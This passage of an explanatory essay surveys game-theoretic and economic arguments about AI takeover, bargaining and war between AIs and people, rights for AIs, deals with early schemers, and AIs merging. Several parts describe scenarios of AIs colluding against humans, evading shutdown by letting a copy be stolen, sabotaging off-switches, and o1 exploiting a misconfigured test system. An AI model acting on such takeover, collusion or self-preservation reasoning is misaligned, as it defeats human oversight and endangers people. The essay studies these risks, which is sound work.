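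Better technology could offset this for a long time, and Barnett thinks wages may well rise at first, but he expects progress to run into physical limits eventually. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers would starve and the resulting shortage of labor would push wages back up. If AIs could run on less energy than people need, wages could stay below that level. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Even then, people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity, if whoever held power let them keep their property or chose to support them.

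Even peaceful trade might benefit people less than comparative advantage implies. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which people and weaker AIs do not adopt the products of far more powerful AIs in any economic equilibrium, and so do not benefit from those products.

Legal proposals for trade with AIs also depend on how long human work keeps its value. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs have more to gain from dealing with each other than from fighting. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who also favours property rights for AIs, says Salib and Goldstein envisage AIs still wanting to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. If robots could do that maintenance, AIs would have much less reason to keep trading with people.

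### A little sunlight

If people had nothing to sell, they might still survive because they take up so little room. Yudkowsky wrote his essay against this hope, which is common among people who want faster AI development. They think the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would not need Earth.

He imagines an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell around the Sun that captures all its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the AI's energy by about that fraction. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. By the same reasoning, an AI with no interest in people would not give up even a tiny share of its energy for them.

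People also could not easily buy the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he would get more than $77 of enjoyment from it and could not get one more cheaply elsewhere. This is a problem for Thompson's suggestion that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage its projects do to them. He reasons that the greater the damage, the harder people would try to find a way to pay. They would certainly be willing, but they would need to offer something that the AI could not make for less than the price of the sunlight.

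The argument assumes that some AI would want nearly all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies profit from AIs that persist with hard problems and will replace any that don't. His example is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a badly configured control system, launched a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. He adds that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. The o1 incident is good evidence of persistence at a set task but much weaker evidence of wanting unlimited energy, since o1 had no use for anything more once it had the answer.

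Yudkowsky says he is arguing only that the size of the Solar System does not protect people from an AI that has no concern for them. He calculates that powering every human body would take 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore keep them alive on a single planet.

The same figures support the main reply to him. If sparing people takes so few resources, an AI needs to care about them only a little to do it. Suppose it values resources in proportion to their amount, and values humanity's survival as much as a billionth of everything it could own. It would leave the gap, because doing so gives up less than half a billionth. A comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The commenter thinks an AI takeover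 would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%.

Slight uncertainty could have a similar effect. An AI might suspect that someone was testing it, or that a distant civilisation would one day judge it by how it had treated the weak. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that killing people would make it lose a thousandth of everything, the expected loss would be a billionth, again more than it would lose by leaving the gap. But an equally small chance that the survivors would build a rival AI or sabotage something important could cancel the benefit of sparing them, and that danger seems less far-fetched than judgement by a distant civilisation. The AI would therefore have to disarm people before the sunlight they need could be its only reason not to spare them.

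An AI that spared humans might lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. The same comment points out that an AI developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. To keep Earth liveable, the AI might have to build more slowly, or move the dirtiest work into space before starting it. A short delay might matter very little to an AI that had no rivals and expected to last billions of years. But an AI racing another AI for control could lose everything by waiting a month, and it would not wait if only a billionth of its concern was for humans.

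*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) traces this dispute to an exchange between Soares and Christiano and describes it as unresolved. Christiano thought it plausible that AIs would be somewhat kind to people, as people are to animals. Estimates of the resources needed to spare people can't settle the dispute, because they show only how much concern would be enough, not whether an AI would have any. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the middle position that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not all of them. An AI with very little concern for people might devote very few resources to them, and it could prevent human extinction by keeping a few thousand people alive, which would take far fewer resources than keeping eight billion alive.

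## Promises, bargaining and war between AIs and people

An AI that cared nothing for people, but wasn't sure it could beat them, might still agree with them on how to divide what both sides wanted. A war would destroy some of it, so both could gain by settling. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, under very broad conditions, states in a dispute have some settlement that both would prefer to a fight, so the puzzle is why they sometimes fight anyway.

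### The range of possible settlements

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fighting causes losses of a to A and b to B. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers a settlement to war if its share is above p − a, and B does if A's share is below p + b. Any split between those two figures is therefore better than war for both sides. The range is a + b wide, so such a split exists whenever fighting causes losses.

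If p is 0.7 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B. Both do better than war under any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8. If A gets 0.7, each side is better off by the 0.1 that war would have cost it.

Now let A be an AI with a 99% chance of winning and a cost of only 0.001. It will refuse any share below 0.989, so peace leaves people at most 1.1%, however terrible the war would be for them. If fighting would cost people more than 0.01, they would do better to surrender everything than to fight, so they might get nothing. The argument shows that a peaceful settlement exists, but not that it is a good one. People could survive on far less than 1.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, if the AI kept its word.

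The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a version of this model to AIs with roughly human abilities. He assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources. If that fraction is 20% and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40% from fighting, and a deal would let them share the 20% that war would destroy. He sets aside AIs that are vastly stronger than people, because the losses from fighting shrink towards zero as the gap in power grows, which leaves the stronger side little reason to bargain.

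Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as whether people switch an AI off. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem in such disputes is one of commitment. In principle, the two sides could draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But neither could trust the other to accept the result, because the loser could still start a war.

### Disagreement about who would win

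The model assumes that both sides know p. Suppose instead that the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 while people put it at 0.4, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI expects to get 0.6 from a war, so it will accept no less. People expect to get 0.5, so they will concede at most 0.5, and no split satisfies both. Bargaining fails whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus their combined loss from fighting.

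An AI and people could try to share what they know, but each side would get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can just take the other's word. Proving a strength may also weaken it. For example, an AI that showed people exactly how it could break into the power grid would help them repair the flaw.

Goldstein thinks AIs and people are unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Scores on capability tests cannot be converted into odds of victory, AIs often behave unpredictably outside the conditions of their training, and there is no earlier war between AIs and people to learn from. Weapons that work on people may also be useless against machines. He accepts that two equally uncertain sides can still reach the same estimate, but he expects AIs to analyse evidence differently from people. He also expects people to be overconfident, because anyone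 who thinks of AIs as docile tools will put humanity's chance of winning at 1 and see no reason to bargain.

The greater the losses from war, the more the two sides can disagree about the odds and still make peace. If each side's losses from fighting were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the AI in the example would settle for 0.4 and people would concede up to 0.7, so they could reach a deal.

### Promises that outlast the power behind them

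Even two sides that agree about everything can fail to make peace if one of them is getting stronger. In a simple example, an AI and people have one unit at stake in each of three periods. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side loses 0.1 in total from fighting, whenever the war starts. The AI has a 50% chance of winning a war that starts in the first period and a 95% chance if it starts later.

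If people fight at once, they can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4 units. If they wait, the AI can give them the whole of the first unit. But from the second period on, the AI could get 0.95 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.8 of the remaining two units by fighting, so it has no reason to leave people more than 0.2. The best peace it can credibly offer is worth 1.2 to them, which is less than 1.4, so they fight.

War is worth 1.4 to each side, less than the 1.5 each would get from an equal division of all three units. The AI would willingly promise that division in the first period, but by the second it would gain by breaking its promise, and people know this in advance. An AI that expects people to attack also has reason to strike first.

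The result depends on how far and how fast the AI's chance of winning rises. If it rose only to 85%, the best credible offer would be worth exactly 1.4, the same as fighting. Peace is also possible if the chance rises to 95% in two steps, to 75% in the second period and 95% in the third. People could then secure up to 0.6 over the last two periods, which makes peace worth up to 1.6 to them, compared with 1.4 for fighting. Goldstein uses the same logic when he warns that sudden jumps in AI capability are among the most dangerous shifts in power, and he proposes limits on how fast capabilities grow.

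People's motive to attack is strongest while the AI is weak. If the AI's chance of winning in the first period were 5%, fighting at once would be worth 2.75 to people. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, before Iraq could build a weapon. Attacking an early AI might only mean deleting a program.

Some concessions would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people if they agreed to let the AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, because allowing even a little self-improvement would allow a small shift in power.

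Distrust can prevent a settlement, but it does not always do so. The Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender from January 1943 on, largely because they thought no deal with Hitler would be enforceable. But Fearon also observes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that long wars often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if distrust was what kept them going.

### Keeping a war limited

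If bargaining failed, both sides might still want to limit the war. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Enemies often limit a war without talking, by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, boundaries so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice them. Examples include coastlines and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein points out that such limits usually protect something on both sides. An army spares enemy civilians partly to protect its own, but an AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be in human cities.

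He suggests that people could create the missing symmetry by giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a particular computing cluster. The physicist Leo Szilard once proposed a similar list for nuclear war. The list seems more practical because it uses things AIs already depend on, but a territory would give them somewhere to build up their strength out of sight.

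### Rights as a way out

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026), considers moderately powerful misaligned AIs, which could do people great harm but could not be sure of winning a war against them. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would support the company if the AI resisted. The company gets the benefit of replacing the AI but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else.

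Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, since it already expects people to shut it down.

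The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking first gives a large advantage, and they acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

A right not to be deleted keeps the peace in one version of the game, but that peace is fragile. With this right, the AI would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys, and people get 3,500 by making it work for them. But if a one-sided attack in the original game were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop a rebellion, which would leave them with 2,999. They would do better by leaving the AI alone, and then it would attack. The AI would also expect people to take the right back, because everything it gains from the right comes at their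 expense.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who threatened to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

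If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than a surprise attack worth 5,000. Both sides then do better by trading, as long as neither knows when the trading will end. Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

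### How much trade it takes

The figure of 1,667 is less reassuring than it looks, because a side that attacks in the game gets 5,000 in total, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. A real AI could trade for years, keep its earnings and then attack, so the only trades that would deter it are those it still expected to make.

Patience matters for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein say that parties who valued later gains less than present ones would simply need more exchanges, but this is true only if the parties are very patient. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which never reaches 5,000. The discount has to be below 0.06% per exchange, which is about 20% a year with one exchange a day but less than 1% a year with one a month. Any risk that the trade will break down counts as part of the discount.

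Trade also leaves mutual attack possible, because each side's best reply to an expected attack is still to attack. If lasting trade is worth V to each side, then with the same numbers an AI should trade only if it puts the probability that people will trade too above 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is 50% if V is 6,000 and 10% if V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein see giving the AI this confidence as one of the law's main uses, because a public grant of rights would show it that people meant to cooperate.

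Trade could solve the three-period problem. Suppose cooperation makes each of the last two periods worth 1.1 instead of 1, and the AI would lose the extra if it attacked. Fighting in the second period is still worth 1.8 to the AI, but now there are 2.2 units to divide, so it can credibly promise people 0.4. Together with the first unit, that gives them 1.4, as much as they would get from an immediate war. With any larger gain, they would prefer peace. But if the AI could produce the extra without people, each later period would have to be worth three times as much as before. The scheme therefore depends on people still having something to offer, as Salib and Goldstein accept.

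### What rights would do to the balance of power

One objection is that an AI could use its money and property to become strong enough to win a war against people. Salib and Goldstein answer that this would happen only if a moderately powerful AI used its rights to grow so strong that it had nothing left to fear from war or gain from trade. They argue that such an AI would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst the rights would delay the war. They concede that people might lose the later war when they could have won an earlier one.

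This answer depends on the prediction that war is nearly certain if AIs have no rights. If people could keep such an AI under control for ten years, or decide not to build it, then giving it property would create an avoidable danger.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would also have no right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, since the violation itself might do no immediate harm. Courts could also deter an AI that owned property by threatening to take it, which they cannot do today.

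They also suggest making sure the AI would lose a lot by going to war. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt the AI far more than it hurt people. In Fearon's model, both increase what the AI would lose by fighting, which increases the share that people can demand. But an AI that foresaw such a system would have reason to sabotage it before doing anything else.

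Another objection is that law binds only while someone can enforce it. Many scholars of international relations think treaties have little effect because states keep them only when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police officers, unlike states, are subject to governments that can enforce the law against them. A judge who thought it wise to honour an AI's contract would still be unlikely to ignore a statute that forbade it. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

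Their reply is more convincing about people than about AIs. Courts can hold a company to its contract with an AI. They can also fine an AI for a small breach, but only self-interest would restrain an AI strong enough to overthrow them. The human side of the bargain is not entirely secure either. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that if AIs with rights did something terrible, people would probably unite against them, and the rights would not stop people from doing so. An AI could draw the same conclusion and would then have less reason to rely on its rights.

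### Deals with early schemers

Legislation is slow, and some researchers want to begin with private deals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. It imagines an AI company in March 2028 that has automated all its software engineering with a model named CoCo-Q. Each copy is about ten times as productive as the engineers it replaced. The company is developing a stronger successor, CoCo-R, and its safety team can't tell whether CoCo-Q or early versions of CoCo-R are scheming.

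The team could offer to pay CoCo-Q to reveal that it is misaligned and to help keep its successors under control. *Making deals with early schemers* gives two reasons why it might accept: a takeover attempt would probably fail, and more capable models will soon replace it. An AI that could win would probably refuse, so the team has to make the offer early, while the AI's alternatives are poor. But if CoCo-Q expects CoCo-R to share its goals, it could stay silent and leave the takeover to its successor. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests varying the training data between generations, so that successive misaligned models are less likely to share goals.

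How much people must offer an AI to keep it from attempting a takeover depends on how it values resources. With a 2% chance of success, it must be offered more than 2% of everything if its utility is linear in resources, but only a little over 0.04% if its utility is the square root of its share. According to the same comment, schemers with diminishing returns would give up on takeover for an extremely small fraction of all future resources.

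People would also need a way to verify what the AI tells them. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one commenter warns that a misaligned AI might be unable to prove that it is misaligned, and that a confession alone would not persuade sceptics. The commenter would pay something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. Paying for admissions gives an AI with nothing to confess a reason to make something up, so most of the payment should depend on evidence that others can check. Another suggestion is to treat acceptance of the deal as a sign of scheming, which could help researchers study how scheming arises. But an AI that expected this would be more reluctant to accept.

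*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, safety researchers or independent funders could start without much political support. Such deals may happen only once, without thousands of later exchanges to keep both sides honest. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, experts disagree about what a deal would involve and whether it is worth considering at all.

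The hardest part may be getting the AI to believe the offer. It cannot sue if the company breaks its promise, and it may no longer be running when payment is due. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) addresses this problem. Other proposals would put the payment in a trust or foundation whose trustees served the AI's interests. The AI would then have to trust the trustees. It would also have to believe that they existed, and a developer testing for misalignment could show it a forged trust deed. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that people have so much control over an AI's situation that it is badly placed to judge what they tell it.

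An AI that distrusts an offer would want a much larger share. Suppose the AI with a 2% chance of taking over thought the offer only 10% likely to be genuine, and expected to get nothing if it was false. The linear AI would then want more than 20% of everything instead of 2%. The square-root AI would want 4% instead of 0.04%, a hundred times as much. Developers who routinely make false offers to AIs in tests may therefore have to offer much more to strike a real deal later.

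## Whether several AIs would combine, and where people would stand

An AI finds it hard to trust an offer from people because it can't see what they intend. Two AIs could learn much more about each other, because each consists of program code and learned numbers that the other can copy, test in private and, in principle, read. Two AIs could also design a new AI together and check every stage of its construction. If this lets AIs make agreements that people can't, several rival AIs might combine into one, and people might have no say in the terms.

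### Programs that read each other's code

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. That changes if the players are programs that read each other's code before they act. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two people who each submit a program to play a single round for them. Suppose both submit this one:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

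Both programs cooperate because their texts match. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 1, while one-sided defection is worth 5 to the defector and 0 to the other player. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3. Neither player gains by switching, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

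He also proves that, in games in general, programs of this kind can secure any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as it would get if all the others set out to punish it. Many combinations can meet that condition, so AIs that could read each other perfectly would still have to bargain over which to adopt. In the example, a shared program could tell one player always to cooperate and the other to cooperate only 40% of the time. The first would get 1.2 on average and the second 4.2. This is an equilibrium too, because a player who refused would get at most 1.

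Requiring identical texts makes the agreement fragile. In an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), someone adds a comment to one copy that doesn't change its behavior, and the other copy defects. AIs from different companies would never match. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations never end. Each program can avoid this by cooperating without simulating the other in a small share of cases, so the chain eventually ends. Even so, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulating programs can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

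*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots can cooperate even though each is waiting for proof that the other will. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Suppose the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate itself, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code, so it can also prove that both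 cooperate. With enough time to search, both programs find that proof, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes software that writes such proofs automatically for pairs of programs.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. People would do badly against either program because they have no source code from which it could prove that they will cooperate.

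Present AI systems have code, but their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers about which nobody can prove much. AIs might avoid this problem by leaving the decision to a short program that both sides can read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can already write programs for these games, including some that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But a short program binds an AI only if the AI can't overrule it afterwards. To settle a dispute over control of the world, the AIs would have to put the program in charge of nearly everything they own.

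### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compares two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each keeps information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company loses money when managers and staff pursue their own interests. Dai thought AIs could escape both sets of problems by building a third AI that maximised a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and property to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. He suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

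Suppose two AIs could fight a war for all resources, the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. By fighting, the stronger AI can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original resources, and the weaker one 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The table compares fighting with two alternatives: a merged agent that divides resources 60:40 between their goals, and a treaty that uses up 5% of all resources on inspections and guards.

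| | Stronger AI | Weaker AI | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Treaty with inspections | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Merger | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The merger's main advantage over the treaty is that it would survive a shift in the balance of power. If the stronger AI's chance of winning later rose to 80%, war would be worth 0.64 to it, more than the treaty gives it, so it would have reason to break the treaty. A merger would leave no separate party to break the agreement, which would solve the commitment problem that makes a rising power so hard to bargain with.

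Merging could also benefit the AIs in ways besides avoiding damage. In Grace's example, one AI wants red things and the other wants cubes. The merged agent could make red cubes, so each unit of energy would serve both goals.

The weights in the average are not the same as shares of the resources. Suppose both AIs' utility is linear in resources, and the new agent gives the stronger AI's utility a weight of 0.6 and the weaker one's a weight of 0.4. It gets the highest total by giving everything to the stronger AI's goal, since every unit counts for more there. The weaker AI would refuse this arrangement. They could instead write the 60:40 division into the design, or choose one goal at random with those odds. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a split of about 69:31, and a 60:40 split requires weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. AIs that could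 describe their goals exactly could easily calculate the weights they needed, but an AI with many conflicting preferences might not know what to ask for.

Dai also considered minds that can't hand everything to a successor but can rewrite their own goals. Many of them could agree to adopt a common goal if a trusted third party checked that they all did. He saw that this might stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs remained, no third party would be left to check them.

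### The deal in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how two AIs might manage without a third party. In one of its two endings, the American AI Agent-5 and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2, which are misaligned in different ways, secretly agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build huge robot factories to keep up.

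In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal. A jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace both of them, and its makers will give it the goal of helping America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch America replace the chips that run Agent-5. The AIs compromise only with each other, and Consensus-1 inherits a mixture of their goals and has no rival. It waits until its factories need the land where people live, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

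The replacement happens gradually, which discourages both AIs from cheating. An AI that backs out when 30% of its machines already run the successor has to fight those machines as well as everything the other side owns. In the 60:40 example, the stronger AI would then control 42% of total strength and face the other 58%. It would lose its advantage once a sixth of its machines ran the successor. Before that, it could gain little more by cheating than by going to war at the start, unless it took the other side by surprise. Either AI might also hide a data centre, but the successor would help search for hidden data centres as it took over more of a country's machines.

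In the scenario, the AIs could not merge without first learning how to give a superintelligence the goals they choose. If they could make it follow a specification, they could also make it follow a treaty between them. Nobody can do this today, so the difficulty that makes AI dangerous to people would also hinder AIs that want to merge. If people learned to do it first, they could use the same method for treaties among themselves. The scenario sets out the steps that would have to work, but it doesn't show how likely any of this is.

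*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up written with the same group, ends better for people. An American AI called Agent-4 expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy and the Chinese AI Deep-1 form a single organisation of hundreds of thousands of instances, and both are embedded throughout the company's work so that neither can defect. They later spread to other countries and gain control of weapons, but still estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They therefore offer a deal to Elara-3, an American AI that is aligned with people, in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Deep-1, by now renamed Deep-2, gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% for America and its allies.

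Three quarters of space is a remarkably large concession to a 10% threat. Elara-3 agrees to it because a war would kill many of the people it cares about and because, like those people, it prefers a safe share to a gamble. The other AIs have neither weakness, so they can ask for more than their strength would justify. Enforcing the deal is also difficult. Factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only the jointly built successor, and governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months. People get a quarter of space because an AI on their side was strong enough to join the negotiations and told the White House what the others had proposed.

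### Whether a large agent can stay unified

In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), Wolf Tivy argues that nothing as large as a merged AI could hold together. He observes that minds and states are unified only while they pursue some narrow aim against outside resistance, and drift apart when the resistance ends. A ruler of the whole world would have no outside enemy. It would still need specialised parts, as a state needs an army, industries and intelligence agencies, and these would compete for resources even if they agreed about ultimate values. They might also disagree about strategy in ways that only large experiments could settle, such as whether to build with heavy industry or with self-replicating machines. Each experiment would then create a faction with an interest in continuing it. Tivy thinks a superintelligent dictator would either lose touch with its subordinates as they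 learned to evade it, or take so many of their conflicts into its own mind that it stopped being coherent.

He adds that values go out of date, because an agent that succeeds changes the world until its original aims no longer clearly apply, as he thinks has happened to the American idea of liberty. The agent then has to adapt, and may end up wanting something quite different.

Tivy finds support in mathematics. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for an AI design that would provably keep its values and cooperate with its own copies, and he says they failed because of limits on what formal systems can prove about themselves. Löb's theorem, one of the obstacles he lists, doesn't rule out agreement between programs, since Barasz and colleagues used it to prove that two FairBots cooperate. But it does create a difficulty for an AI that builds a successor.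 If a formal system could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if provable, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every statement, including false ones. An AI therefore can't completely prove that a successor that reasons as it does will never go wrong.

But some governments have ruled for centuries without being able to prove that their armies would stay loyal. A singleton in Bostrom's sense can also contain many agents with conflicting aims. Those agents could still agree to keep outsiders from getting control, much as rival ministries defend the same border.

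The longer an AI has to last, the more unity it needs. Suppose a merged AI has a 1% chance each year of breaking up in civil war. It has a 99% chance of surviving the year it might need to remove people from power, a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the risk below about one in 1.4 million a year. Tivy's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a singleton would rule forever, but only weak reason to doubt that one would take over. If the AI later broke up, that would not bring back the people it had killed. Tivy himself expects that AI will cause human extinction if it works as well as its makers hope, and he recommends slowing it down so that more of what people value survives the change.

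AIs might also hold together better than the human organisations he draws his evidence from. Copies of one AI start with the same goals, can exchange memories directly, and can restore an earlier version of a copy that has drifted. But copies that do different work will learn different things, and the more often an AI resets them, the less it benefits from what they have learned.

### A chance of everything or a share of it

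If several AIs might combine into one, it matters a great deal whether any of them are on people's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people are safer with many AIs, using an example in which each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. In a large population of superintelligences, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as people's advocates.

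Which is better depends on how much people value a tenth of the world's resources compared with all of them. In this table, having all of them is worth 1.

| How people value resources | 10% chance of everything | A certain tenth |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| By the square root of the amount | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Fully satisfied by a tenth | 0.10 | 1 |

Most people care far more about surviving and living well than about owning distant galaxies, so the bottom row is probably closest to their real preferences. Someone who thought the future's value rose in proportion to the resources devoted to it would have no preference between the two.

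The comparison assumes that there are many AIs and that their goals vary independently. With only a few, there might be no aligned AI. The chance of at least one aligned AI is 19% with two AIs, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. But AI companies use similar methods and data, so their AIs could all go wrong in the same way. If the AIs were either all aligned or all misaligned, people's chances would still be 10% however many AIs there were.

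A tenth of the AIs will get a tenth of the resources if they are as strong as the others and the others prefer to bargain with them, but they may get nothing if the other nine tenths combine against them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They also warn that AIs might fight long, pointless wars with people as the civilian casualties, and they call their preference for many AIs tentative.

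The danger of war would have to be high to reverse that preference. Suppose people survive if there is at least one aligned AI and no war among the AIs. With five AIs, their chance of survival is 41% multiplied by the chance of peace. This is better than the 10% chance under a single AI unless war is more than about 76% likely. With two AIs, that threshold falls to about 47%. These thresholds are generous because they assume that one aligned AI can protect people, however weak it is.

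### Naam's case for many AIs

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam worries more about the people who would own a single AI than about the AI. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk, and his family left a dictatorship in Egypt when he was three. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that AI is an information technology, closer to the printing press than to nuclear weapons. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI called for full control of the presses because they could spread evils as well as useful books. Within a generation, Martin Luther had used them to break the Church's monopoly.

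He wants several companies to compete at the frontier and freely available models to exist alongside theirs, so that more people could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and developers could use each other's AIs to check their own. He expects attacks on software to get worse in the near future, because attackers adapt faster than defenders, but thinks defence has the advantage in the long run. In a shorter statement of the same view, Naam says that those who want a single AI should have to prove their case, because there is so much historical evidence that concentrated power does harm. One reader replied that diversity isn't good in itself, and asked him to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

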